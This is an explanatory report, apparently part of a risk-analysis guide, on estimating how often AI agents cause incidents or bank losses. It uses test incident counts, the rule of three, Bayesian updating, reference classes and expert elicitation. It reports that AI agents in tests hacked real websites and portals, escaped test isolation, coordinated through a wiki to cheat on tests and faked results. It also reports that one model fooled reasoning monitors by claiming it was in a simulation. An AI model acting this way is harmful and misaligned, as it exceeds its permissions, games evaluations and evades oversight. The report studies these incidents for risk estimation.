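Safeguards explain less of the gap, because the incidents in all three organisations' tests happened with hacking filters off or reduced. But safeguards matter a great deal when applying these rates to products on sale, where the filters are normally on.

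A rate is therefore of little use without its conditions. "AI agents go rogue 8% of the time" is not meaningful because it omits the model, the task, the internet access and the filters, all of which are stated in "about 21% of runs, for Mythos 5 on a hard hacking task with open internet access and no filters."

### Incidents that nobody has found

Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Of the three organisations in the first report, Anthropic had reached two by the time it published. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so an analyst who relied on their reports would have counted zero incidents.

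If a search finds a fraction d of the incidents, the true number is roughly the number found divided by d. Comparing two searches of the same records gives a rough estimate of d, a method biologists use to count fish. Anthropic's wider scan found four incidents, including all three from the first search, so the first search's detection rate was about 3/4. Dividing three by 3/4 gives an estimated total of four, which suggests that the wider scan missed none.

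That estimate assumes that the searches were independent, but they weren't. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the second search, and both searches relied on AI to find suspicious runs. Both could have missed an incident that is hard for an AI reviewer to recognise, so four is best treated as a minimum. For example, when Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to judge that no real harm was occurring.

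Outsiders found some of the later OpenAI cases. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tests. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had traced agents to 12 more websites. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covers further incidents that the company itself reported. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes OpenAI's own findings and an attempted hack of a Department of Education website, which the research lab Transluce discovered. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the other activity it found to OpenAI.

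Discovery and disclosure also take time. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in mid-August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Insurers face the same delay with claims and use how long past claims took to arrive to correct for it. If only half of incidents usually come to light within three months, the analyst should double the count for the latest quarter.

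More cases may still emerge. Stanciuc (2026) reports that formal EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open this month (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Adding these cases together would not produce a usable numerator for a rate, because they range from reading public data to breaking into a company. OpenAI has argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. METR's list has 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but the list includes agents that faked results as well as agents that broke out of tests.

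### Four incidents with one cause

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, Irregular, and depended on an internet connection that should have been closed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI had a very similar case, also with Irregular. Probably none of these incidents would have happened if Irregular and its clients had agreed on the set-up, so they are closer to one event with several consequences than to five separate events.

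Suppose, for example, that a developer uses tests from 10 suppliers, each supplier has a 10% chance of leaving the internet open in a given year, and an open connection leads to four incidents on average. The developer should expect four incidents a year. If incidents were independent, the chance of a year with none would be exp(−4), or 1.8%. The chance is actually 36%, because in many years no supplier makes the mistake. In other years the developer may have eight or more incidents.

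Shared causes also make the estimate less certain. For four independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 1.1 to 10.2, a factor of about nine. For a single event, it runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a factor of more than 200. An analyst who treats the four Anthropic incidents as independent will therefore be far too confident.

The other two tests have the same problem. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI's 700 agents coordinated through a message board, so they count as one attack. For each case, the analyst can separately estimate how often the conditions for an incident arise and how many runs go wrong once they do. The incidents provide plenty of evidence about the second quantity but very little about the first.

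### Statistics for zero events and small counts

When a search finds nothing, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Suppose each of n independent runs has a probability p of an incident. As with the bank's annual rate, the chance of seeing none is close to exp(−np) when p is small, and it falls to 5% when np is about 3. Any value of p above 3/n would make the clean record a surprise, so the 95% upper limit is:

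upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The five models with no incidents at AISI had 44 runs between them, so their average rate could be as high as 3/44, or about 7%. That is slightly below the 8% for the whole test.

The bank can apply the rule to its own history. Ten years without a loss to an AI agent gives an upper limit of 3/10 = 0.3 losses a year, which is too high to be useful. Even that limit is too low, because criminals have had capable agents for only a small part of the ten years. A group of 1,000 similar banks with no such loss in the past year would give a limit of 0.003 losses per bank a year. If only half of such losses become known, the group's record counts as 500 bank-years and the limit doubles to 0.006.

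The rule gives a limit, not a best guess, and it ignores everything else the analyst knows. The gamma-Poisson update combines prior knowledge with new counts. The analyst describes the starting belief about the annual rate r with a gamma distribution, a curve that covers only positive values and has two settings, a shape a and an exposure b. The average of the curve is a/b. The starting belief is worth about as much as having already seen a events in b years of exposure. If the analyst then observes k events in t more years, the new belief is another gamma distribution:

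- new shape = a + k
- new exposure = b + t
- new average rate = (a + k) / (b + t)

The rule follows from multiplying two formulas. The gamma curve is proportional to r^(a−1) × exp(−br), and the Poisson probability of k events in exposure t is proportional to r^k × exp(−rt). Their product is proportional to r^(a+k−1) × exp(−(b+t)r), which is a gamma curve with a + k in place of a and b + t in place of b.

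The bank's estimate was 0.04 losses a year. The table shows how two analysts would revise it after learning about 50 more bank-years at similar banks. One holds the estimate weakly, as if it came from 1 loss in 25 bank-years, and the other holds it more firmly, as if it came from 4 losses in 100.

| Starting belief | Average at the start | After 50 bank-years with no loss | After 50 bank-years with one loss |
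|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 25 | 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| a = 4, b = 100 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

With few events, the result depends heavily on the starting belief. Both analysts began with a rate of 0.04 and saw the same data, but after 50 bank-years without a loss, the analyst with the firmer starting belief estimates a rate twice as high as the other's. An analyst should therefore report b and explain why they chose it.

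The new exposure often needs adjusting first. If half of all losses go unreported, 50 bank-years count as 25, and the weaker belief falls only to 1/50 = 0.02. If the rate of attacks doubles every year, a bank-year from last year counts as half a bank-year at today's rate.

No such adjustment can correct for data that come from a different kind of activity. An analyst could start with AISI's result, a = 10 and b = 122, and update it with the seven incidents in Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, which would give 17 incidents in about 481 million runs, or 3.5 per 100 million. AISI's 8% would all but disappear because the formula assumes that every run has the same rate, even though Anthropic's evidence doesn't contradict AISI's result.

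### Counting near misses

Nuclear regulators have long had to estimate the probability of accidents that hardly ever happen. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that studies precursors, which are events that went part of the way to damaging a reactor core. Plant operators must report certain failures. The regulator's analysts use a model of the plant that contains the combinations of failures that would damage the core. They mark the equipment that failed in the event as failed, leave the rest at its normal probability of failure, and calculate the probability that core damage would follow.

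An event counts as a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if that probability is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. There was no accident, but the regulator put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

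Banks could do the same with intrusions. Suppose 100 similar banks report that criminals' agents got into their systems eight times in a year without causing a loss. In the bank's model, an agent that gets in has a 20% chance of causing a loss of $1 million. The eight intrusions therefore count as 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 expected losses in 100 bank-years, or 0.016 a year for each bank, whereas counting only actual losses would give zero.

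The analyst should count every intrusion at the same stage, because giving extra weight to those that got furthest would bias the result. If two of the eight reached the payment system, where the chance of a loss is 40%, weighting them separately would give a total of 6 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.0, instead of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The higher total is wrong because the 20% chance already includes the possibility that an intruder reaches the payment system.

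The near misses are also a check on the 20% figure. If it is right, eight intrusions in a row would end without a loss 17% of the time, so the record does not contradict it. Thirty intrusions in a row without a loss would be strong evidence that 20% is too high.

Test incidents can serve as precursors in an estimate of unsanctioned agent actions. The analyst lists the barriers between the agent and a loss, notes which ones failed or were missing in the test, and estimates how likely the remaining ones are to fail in ordinary use. In Anthropic's incidents, isolation from the internet had failed by accident, and Anthropic had removed the filters on purpose. Anthropic later checked the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three.

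Three successes out of three are limited evidence that the filters are reliable, because filters that missed 63% of such cases would have a 5% chance of stopping three in a row. In AISI's most serious case, the last barrier was a person who reviewed a piece of malicious code and refused to accept it. AISI considers the margin narrow in several cases.

The nuclear programme has advantages that AI lacks. The regulator knows how many reactors are running, operators have a legal duty to report, and engineers have detailed models of how each plant can fail. METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. That would supply some of the missing data, but precursor analysis would also need the number of runs without an incident.

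### From test runs to deployment

A developer may test a model on a few thousand tasks before releasing it to users who give it billions. If 1,000 test runs produce no incident, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the incident rate, or 3,000 incidents in a million runs. A clean test on that scale provides almost no evidence about whether rare incidents will occur after release.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast risk across a large number of prompts from a smaller test. For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most prompts and much larger for a few. The researchers plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the share of prompts that are at least that risky. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals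 with extremes such as record floods, suggests that the riskiest prompts will fall close to a straight line. The researchers extend this line to estimate how high p would be among the riskiest of a larger number of prompts.

In an invented test of 1,000 tasks, the 100th riskiest task has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of an incident each time an agent attempts it, and the 10th riskiest has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend is a straight line on the researchers' scale, the exponent shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten.

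| Number of tasks | Expected chance of an incident for the riskiest task |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% |

Running each of the 1,000 test tasks once would almost certainly produce no incident, since the expected number is 0.013. Running a million such tasks once each would produce about 13 incidents.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of prompts. The method predicted behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test. It works only if the prompts after release resemble those in the test. They may not if criminals search for prompts that get past the model's safeguards, or if the model or its safeguards change.

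Measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance by repetition takes tens of thousands of attempts at the same task, which is feasible for short answers but difficult for long agent runs. Each of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Researchers can save effort by restarting a run just before the critical decision. Anthropic did this with an internal research model that had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so it was partly luck that it stopped in the original run.

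The method also treats runs as separate. At OpenAI, agents that could not solve their tasks alone pooled what they had found, and testing one agent at a time would have missed this. Anthropic itself says that building tests that represent how a model will behave after release is an open research problem.

### What the counts mean for the bank

The bank's annual rate was the product of 4 attempts a year, a 5% chance of access and a 20% chance that access costs $1 million. The 2026 incidents bear mainly on the chance of access. They show that agents can get into real companies' systems without anyone choosing the steps, and that the companies may not notice. They do not give a success rate for attacks on banks, because the agents reached whatever targets their tasks led them to, and nobody has counted the well-defended systems they tried and failed to enter.

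The models also differed from those most criminals can use. AISI states that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. This difference may not last, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

Results from hired testers would be more direct evidence on access. Suppose the bank's analyst treats the 5% as equivalent to 1 success in 20 attempts, and the testers' agent then gets into a realistic copy of the bank's systems in 3 of 40 attempts. Updating the same way gives (1 + 3) / (20 + 40) = 6.7%. With the other factors unchanged, the annual rate rises from 0.04 to 0.053, and the chance of at least one loss in a year rises from 3.9% to 5.2%. If all three successes came through the same flaw, the bank can fix it, and the analyst should not count them as three separate successes.

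The incidents provide little evidence on the third factor because the agents were trying to pass tests, not to steal. In one Anthropic run, the agent tried to get money to pay for a phone number, but failed. Moving $1 million out of a bank requires getting past payment checks that none of these tests included.

The counts don't measure the number of attempts, because nobody in these cases decided to rob anyone. Multiplying 8%, or 4 per 100,000, by the number of agents in the world would therefore not give a number of crimes. An analyst has to estimate attempts from other evidence, such as how quickly criminals took up earlier hacking tools or how often past computer worms hit companies like the bank.

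## Choosing and combining reference classes

The bank's figure of 0.04 losses a year came from details of its own case. An analyst can also start by setting those details aside and asking how often similar organisations have had such losses. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, building on work with Amos Tversky, called this the outside view. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) describes it as considering relevant reference classes but not specific plans.

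Kahneman's own example was a team he led to write a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in about two years, but they took eight. After they made their estimate, one of them recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects past projects of the same kind, works out the distribution of their cost overruns, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution. Railways in Flyvbjerg's data cost about 45% more than planned on average, so a planner with no good reason to expect better should add roughly that much to the budget.

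### One bank in many classes

Choosing a reference class is harder for the bank's analyst than for railway planners, who know which projects count as railways. Suppose that criminals of every kind have caused 12 losses of at least $1 million in 1,000 bank-years, a rate of 0.012 a year. The bank is mid-sized and runs old payment software, and banks like that have had 3 such losses in 100 bank-years, or 0.03 a year. Each rate is correct for its class. The narrow class resembles the bank more closely, but it has fewer cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wider (0.006 to 0.088, compared with 0.006 to 0.021 for the broad class).

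The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The problem arises when probability is defined as a frequency, and Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, where a doctor who treats a patient's probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts to base it on.

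An insurer with records on thousands of banks is better placed than a single bank to test whether size or old software predicts losses. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case. The bank's analyst therefore has to argue for a class. A feature such as old software should narrow the class only if there is reason to think it changes the rate and enough cases remain to measure the change.

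### Five candidate classes for AI agent attacks

| Reference class | What carries over to AI agents | What breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions by human criminals | Motives, targets, payment checks, ways of moving stolen money | People need pay, skill and sleep, which limits attempts and gives the bank time to react |
| Self-spreading malware | Speed, low cost per extra victim, one flaw exposing many companies at once | Most of it follows fixed instructions and cannot work out how to get past a bank's payment checks |
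| Earlier automation, such as password-guessing programs and rented phishing kits | The fall in cost per attempt, and how fast criminals adopted the tools and defenders adapted | Each tool automated one or two steps and left the rest to a person |
| Insider misuse | An intruder with valid access who adapts to the controls | Insiders are few, fear arrest and rarely act at many banks at once |
| Accidents with newly deployed technology | High early rates that fall as users learn, and design faults common to all users | Accidents don't search for a victim's weak points |

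One reason not to rely on human intrusions alone is that automated attacks can be faster. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, report that WannaCry, self-spreading malware from 2017, doubled its infections about every 1.2 hours and reached some 230,000 computers in seven hours. AI also shortens the preparation. Attackers have historically needed days or weeks to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos built working attacks for 18 of 21 Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix becoming available. A bank that installs fixes within a week would have been safe from most human attackers, so its good record reflects how slowly they worked.

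An agent's cost per attempt probably lies between a human crew's and a worm's. A human crew has to put skilled hours into every intrusion. Halstead and Righetti put the staff cost of EternalBlue, the stolen US government hacking tool behind WannaCry, at roughly $180,000 to $910,000. Once someone had built the worm, each extra victim cost almost nothing. An agent uses paid computing time on each target but few skilled hours, so the bank will probably face more attempts than the human record suggests.

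Correlated failure matters most to insurers. Human crews mostly succeed or fail separately, while a worm can hit every company that has the same unfixed flaw on the same day. Agents running on the same AI model share its strengths, so a method that works at one bank may work at hundreds in the same week. The overlap could also help defenders, who may find the same flaws first if they use similar models. Halstead and Righetti think that differences in models, prompts and tools could weaken this effect.

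For the bank's question, human intrusions are the best starting class because the target and the money are the same. But using 0.012 for agents assumes they will cause as many losses next year as people have caused in the past. If agents replaced people in half of these crimes without adding new ones, the rate of AI agent attacks would be 0.006. Insider misuse and technology accidents are more useful for estimating unsanctioned agent actions, where the agent often has legitimate access and nobody intends the harm.

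### GovAI's study of worms

For the malware class, Halstead and Righetti of the research organisation GovAI examined in detail how much AI would raise the damage from worms that spread by themselves and wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They left out worms that rewrite their own code after release, so in their scenario AI helps people build the worms but does not control them.

Halstead and Righetti's history of worms draws on Tom Johansmeyer's list of major cyberattacks, which includes 17 worms between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen of them appeared by the end of 2004, and individual hackers probably launched most of those with a known or suspected source. Email providers then began filtering spam, and Microsoft changed its settings so that the share of Windows XP users with up-to-date software rose from 5% to 90%. The list has only two worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Counting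 from 1998 to 2004 would give a rate of nearly two major worms a year. Halstead and Righetti count from 2009 and get a rate of about 13% a year for data-damaging worms that cost at least $1 billion.

Even the 13% may rest on one leak. Both 2017 worms used tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen from the US National Security Agency and published that April. North Korea launched WannaCry and Russia launched NotPetya within about two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti infer that the scarce ingredient is an "elite exploit", which they define as code that takes control of a computer remotely, needs no click from the user, gains at least administrator rights and works on more than 10 million systems.

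The cost of past worms is hard to establish. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on an academic study that added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue along their supply chains. A cruder calculation based on a Ukrainian minister's remark gives $2.6 billion in total. Halstead and Righetti's final estimates are about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

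Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, they multiply the chance that it is able to launch such a worm by the chance that at least one member would want to, and then combine the classes:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage per attack gives the expected damage from the year's first major worm. For the top states, the authors' median estimates are 95% for capability and 3% for willingness, which multiply to 2.9%. For states such as North Korea and Iran, they are 33% and 4%, which multiply to 1.3%. Hobbyists almost certainly include someone willing, but they have almost no capability. The total is about 4% a year, a third of the rate from the historical count. That count includes only two worms, both of which depended on the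 same leak, so we can't tell from the record which figure is better.

The formula handles large classes badly. In the survey behind the study, the estimated number of lone professional hackers was 10,000 or more. If AI enabled a quarter of them to write elite exploits, at least 2,500 people could do it. But entering 25% as the capability means a 25% chance that the whole class could do it. Halstead and Righetti say a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

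### What the worm survey found

The authors ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, paid them an average of about $700 each, and gave them a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' own numbers. Thirteen superforecasters (people with top scores in forecasting tournaments) and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. In a second wave that winter, 13 superforecasters and only four experts answered.

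Respondents estimated the risk in 2026, first assuming no further progress in AI and then assuming a scenario called "Elite Exploit Uplift". In that scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could produce an elite exploit in three months of full-time work with help from AI that has no safeguards and that anyone can download.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
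| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same chance with uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought uplift would multiply the risk by roughly two to five, which is more believable than their baseline estimates of annual damage. The historical count implies damage of about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti call the $10 billion and $15 billion baselines implausible. The respondents' own probabilities, combined with damage of $10 billion to $100 billion per attack, also imply lower baselines of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters, counting only the first major worm.

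The groups disagreed most about criminals. For a team of ten experienced hackers, the category that covers well-known crime groups, the authors estimated willingness at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. The authors argue that a worm would draw too much police attention to a gang, and they cite the Conficker worm, whose makers never used it for a major attack. That argument applies less to the bank, since a quiet theft draws less attention than a global outage.

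The experts were a convenience sample, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers, and nobody can score forecasts about a hypothetical test result. The median respondent in each group expected uplift around 2030 or later. In 2026, Mythos produced 181 working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws, compared with two from an earlier Claude model, and the authors now consider those dates conservative. Their estimate that uplift would cause an extra $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year is best read as an order of magnitude.

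### How past events could have gone worse

Catastrophe modellers, who estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes for insurers, use counterfactual analysis to learn more from a short record. For each past event, they identify where luck limited the damage, then estimate how large the loss would have been without that luck and how likely that outcome was.

Luck limited the damage from WannaCry. The worm's code checked for an unregistered web address and stopped encrypting files if the address responded. A researcher registered the address about seven hours into the attack. Extrapolating the same doubling rate for another ten hours raises infections from 230,000 to 78 million and damage from $2 billion to $674 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider this far too high because defenders would have disconnected machines, the worm would have run out of new victims, and a company that has already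 shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail.

They also scaled NotPetya's cost up from Ukraine to the world. The minister's estimate of 0.5% of national income gives $408 billion, while replacing 5% of the world's computers would cost only $25 billion. Lloyd's, the insurance market, had published scenarios of a global worm costing $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have cost around $100 billion. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

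An analyst needs to give a worst case a probability before including it in an estimate. The two worms' actual losses, $1 billion and $10 billion, average about $0.7 billion a year over 16 years. If each worm had a 10% chance of costing $100 billion (an invented figure), the average rises to $1.9 billion. The analyst should also consider how events could have gone better, because considering only how they could have gone worse overstates the danger. If the leak of the stolen tools had only an even chance of happening, and there would have been no worms without it, the average falls to $0.9 billion.

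The bank's analyst can rework the human intrusions in the same way. Suppose that during the 1,000 bank-years, other banks also froze ten stolen transfers of more than $1 million because the thieves waited overnight to move the money on. If an agent would have moved it within minutes in eight of those cases, the count rises from 12 to 20 and the rate from 0.012 to 0.02 per bank-year. This adjusts the class for speed, one of the features that make it a poor match for agents.

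### Events that have never happened

Some classes contain no events at all. Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, still gives a probability. It assumes a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success, and treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After S successes in T trials:

chance of success on the next trial = (S + 1) / (T + 2)

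The rule gives a bank with ten loss-free years a 1/12, or 8.3%, chance of such a loss in the next year. It never gives zero because it works as if the analyst had already seen one success and one failure. For the same reason, it gives a bank a 50% chance of such a loss in its first year, which few people would consider realistic.

Davidson met this problem when estimating the chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. Counting 64 years of failure from 1956, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of success by 2036. Davidson's semi-informative priors replace the hidden assumptions with four explicit choices: the chance of success on the first trial, how quickly failures should lower it, when to start counting, and what counts as a trial. In the simplest version, with a first-trial chance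 of 1 in X:

chance on the next trial after n failures = 1 / (X + n)

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson looked at how often ambitious research fields had succeeded and favoured an X between 100 and 1,000. With X at 300, the 20% falls to 4%. Davidson's answers ranged from 1% to 28%, depending on the start date, first-trial chance and kind of trial. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a "first trial" is too vague to have a sensible probability.

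The length of a trial should not matter, but with Laplace's rule it does. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%. If each year is a trial, it is 48%. They propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit, for S events in T years and a forecast of t years:

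chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

If the analyst starts the observation period at the first known event, that event should not count towards S, because the choice of start date guaranteed that it would be included.

The table applies these rules to the bank, which has never had such a loss. The count starts either ten years ago or two years ago, when criminals in this example first had capable agents.

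| Method | Ten years without a loss | Two years without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, yearly trials | 8.3% | 25% |
| Laplace, monthly trials | 9.0% | 32% |
| Sevilla and Erdil | 9.1% | 33% |
| Davidson, first-year chance of 1 in 50 | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The two-year count is more relevant, but it provides so little evidence that the starting assumption determines the result. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait, as there is here. Davidson's method is steadier only because the analyst supplied the 1 in 50, which has to come from a reference class.

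What counts as a trial also matters when activity is growing. Suppose agents make one serious attempt on the bank in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, and the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. If each year is a trial, also starting at 1%, the chance of a loss in the third year is 1.0% after two years without one. If each attempt is a trial, the chance that at least one of the third year's four attempts succeeds is 3.8% after three failures. Attempts are the better unit for the bank if someone can count them.

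### Averaging the rates

The bank's analyst has two estimates, 0.04 from the decomposition and 0.012 from human intrusions. The analyst can combine them by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 0.022. The geometric mean suits rates that differ by large factors because it treats an estimate three times too high and one three times too low as equal errors.

Worms could supply a third rate. If a major worm has a 13% chance of appearing each year and costs one bank in 40 at least $1 million, the bank's rate is 0.13/40, or about 0.003. The geometric mean of all three rates is the cube root of 0.04 × 0.012 × 0.003, which is 0.011. Adding the worm rate halved the estimate, although the analyst learned nothing new about the bank or the criminals.

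An analyst could get almost any answer within the range by adding classes until the average looked right. Choosing the classes and their weights before looking up the rates makes this harder. Equal weights are hard to defend here, because worms resemble the bank's event much less than human intrusions do. With weights of 50% for human intrusions, 40% for the decomposition and 10% for worms, the geometric mean is 0.017. Classes that share most of their cases, such as "thefts from banks" and "thefts from financial companies", should split one weight.

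The geometric mean is unsuitable for calculating an expected loss. If the analyst thinks one of the three rates is right but can't tell which, the expected number of losses a year is the ordinary average of the rates, 0.018. At $3 million per loss, that comes to $55,000 a year, compared with $34,000 using the geometric mean. A defence that costs $50,000 a year and would prevent every such loss is therefore worth buying according to the ordinary average, but not according to the geometric mean.

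The analyst should also decide how much weight to give a class relative to new evidence. Entering 12 losses in 1,000 bank-years at full strength in the gamma-Poisson update would count past human crimes as if they were AI agent attacks. Counting the class at a tenth of its size, as 1.2 losses in 100 bank-years, keeps the rate at 0.012 but lets new cases change it more. One AI agent loss in 50 further bank-years would then raise the rate to 2.2/150, or 0.015, compared with 13/1,050, or 0.0124, at full strength.

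A report to the directors should list each rate with the count and exposure behind it, the reason for including it and its weight. For this bank, the estimated chance of a loss in the next 12 months is 0.3% based on worms, 1.2% based on human intrusions and 3.9% based on the decomposition. The geometric mean is 1.1%. The spread from 0.3% to 3.9% shows only how far the answer depends on the choice of method and class, so it is not a confidence interval. Each rate also has its own uncertainty, and all three could be too low if agents turn out to combine a worm's speed with a human thief's ability to adapt.

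## Selecting experts and asking them for numbers

The incident record and the reference classes provide little evidence about how many serious attempts AI agents will make on the bank next year, so the analyst has to ask people who know the field. Researchers call this expert elicitation when it follows set rules for choosing the people, wording the questions and combining the answers.

### Whom to ask

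Each of the professions below knows part of the answer.

| Group | What its members see | What they lack | Interest to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident responders | How real intruders got in and what they did next | Attacks that failed or that nobody noticed | Their firms sell help after attacks |
| Offensive security researchers | How hard it is to get an agent into a defended network | How criminals choose victims | Their firms sell tests and tools |
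| AI evaluators | What the newest models can do, sometimes before release | How banks stop stolen money from leaving | AI developers employ them or control their access to models |
| Insurers | Claims and costs at many companies | Uninsured losses, and often whether AI took part | High estimates support high premiums |
| Trained forecasters | Base rates, and how to express doubt as a number | Technical knowledge of attacks | Usually little, beyond who pays them |

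Incident responders and insurers can best estimate the number of attempts, while researchers and evaluators can best estimate the chance of access. Forecasters are more useful for testing other people's reasoning. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI had superforecasters question the experts' rationales because people who know a field well may have little practice with probabilities.

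Within a profession, reputation is a poor guide to who will give good estimates. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to forecast quantities such as starfish density and water temperature on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, then compared the answers with measurements. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet men's 80% intervals typically contained the true value 61% of the time, against 81% for women's, which were somewhat wider. None of the most accurate people had been recommended by their peers. The participants all knew enough to understand the questions, so these results don't support asking just anyone.

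Employers' interests can bias a panel's estimate in either direction. Someone at an AI developer may lean towards a low figure and someone at a security firm towards a high one, without either being dishonest. The analyst should record each expert's employer, clients and investments, and calculate the estimate with and without the experts who stand to gain from it. If leaving out the experts from security firms cuts the estimate from 4% to 2%, the analyst should tell the directors.

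Low response rates are harder to correct. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 the second. A 2022 survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 17%, and one critic argued that those worried about AI were more likely to reply. Suppose the bank's analyst invites 100 people, 20 of whom would put the chance of a loss at 10% and 80 at 2%. Their average is 3.6%. If half of the more worried group replies but only one in eight of the others does, the panel has ten people from each group and its average is 6%. To check for this bias, the analyst can phone a few of those who declined and ask each for a single number.

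A panel doesn't need to be large. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight experts. In the reef study, the combined answers of all 58 people who finished were no better than those of the average group of five to nine. Averaging cancels errors that differ between people but not errors they share. If half of the variance in each expert's error is shared, eight experts cut the typical error to 75% of one person's, and 58 experts cut it only to 71%. Adding someone from a new field, such as a first insurer, will therefore usually help more than adding a sixth hacker. About a quarter of the reef study's participants dropped out, so Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people for each group.

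### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five procedures for use in healthcare decisions. Three of them (Delphi, IDEA and SHELF) differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other.

In a **Delphi** study, the experts usually don't meet. A coordinator sends them the questions, collects their private answers and circulates a summary without names. The experts revise their answers, and the coordinator may repeat the cycle before combining the final answers with a formula such as a plain average. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior analyst to contradict a famous one, or for an AI company's employee to contradict the company. It also makes misunderstandings harder to spot. O'Hagan reports that the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt to collect probability distributions this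 way failed. The experts had received detailed instructions by email, but their answers showed they had either not read or not understood them.

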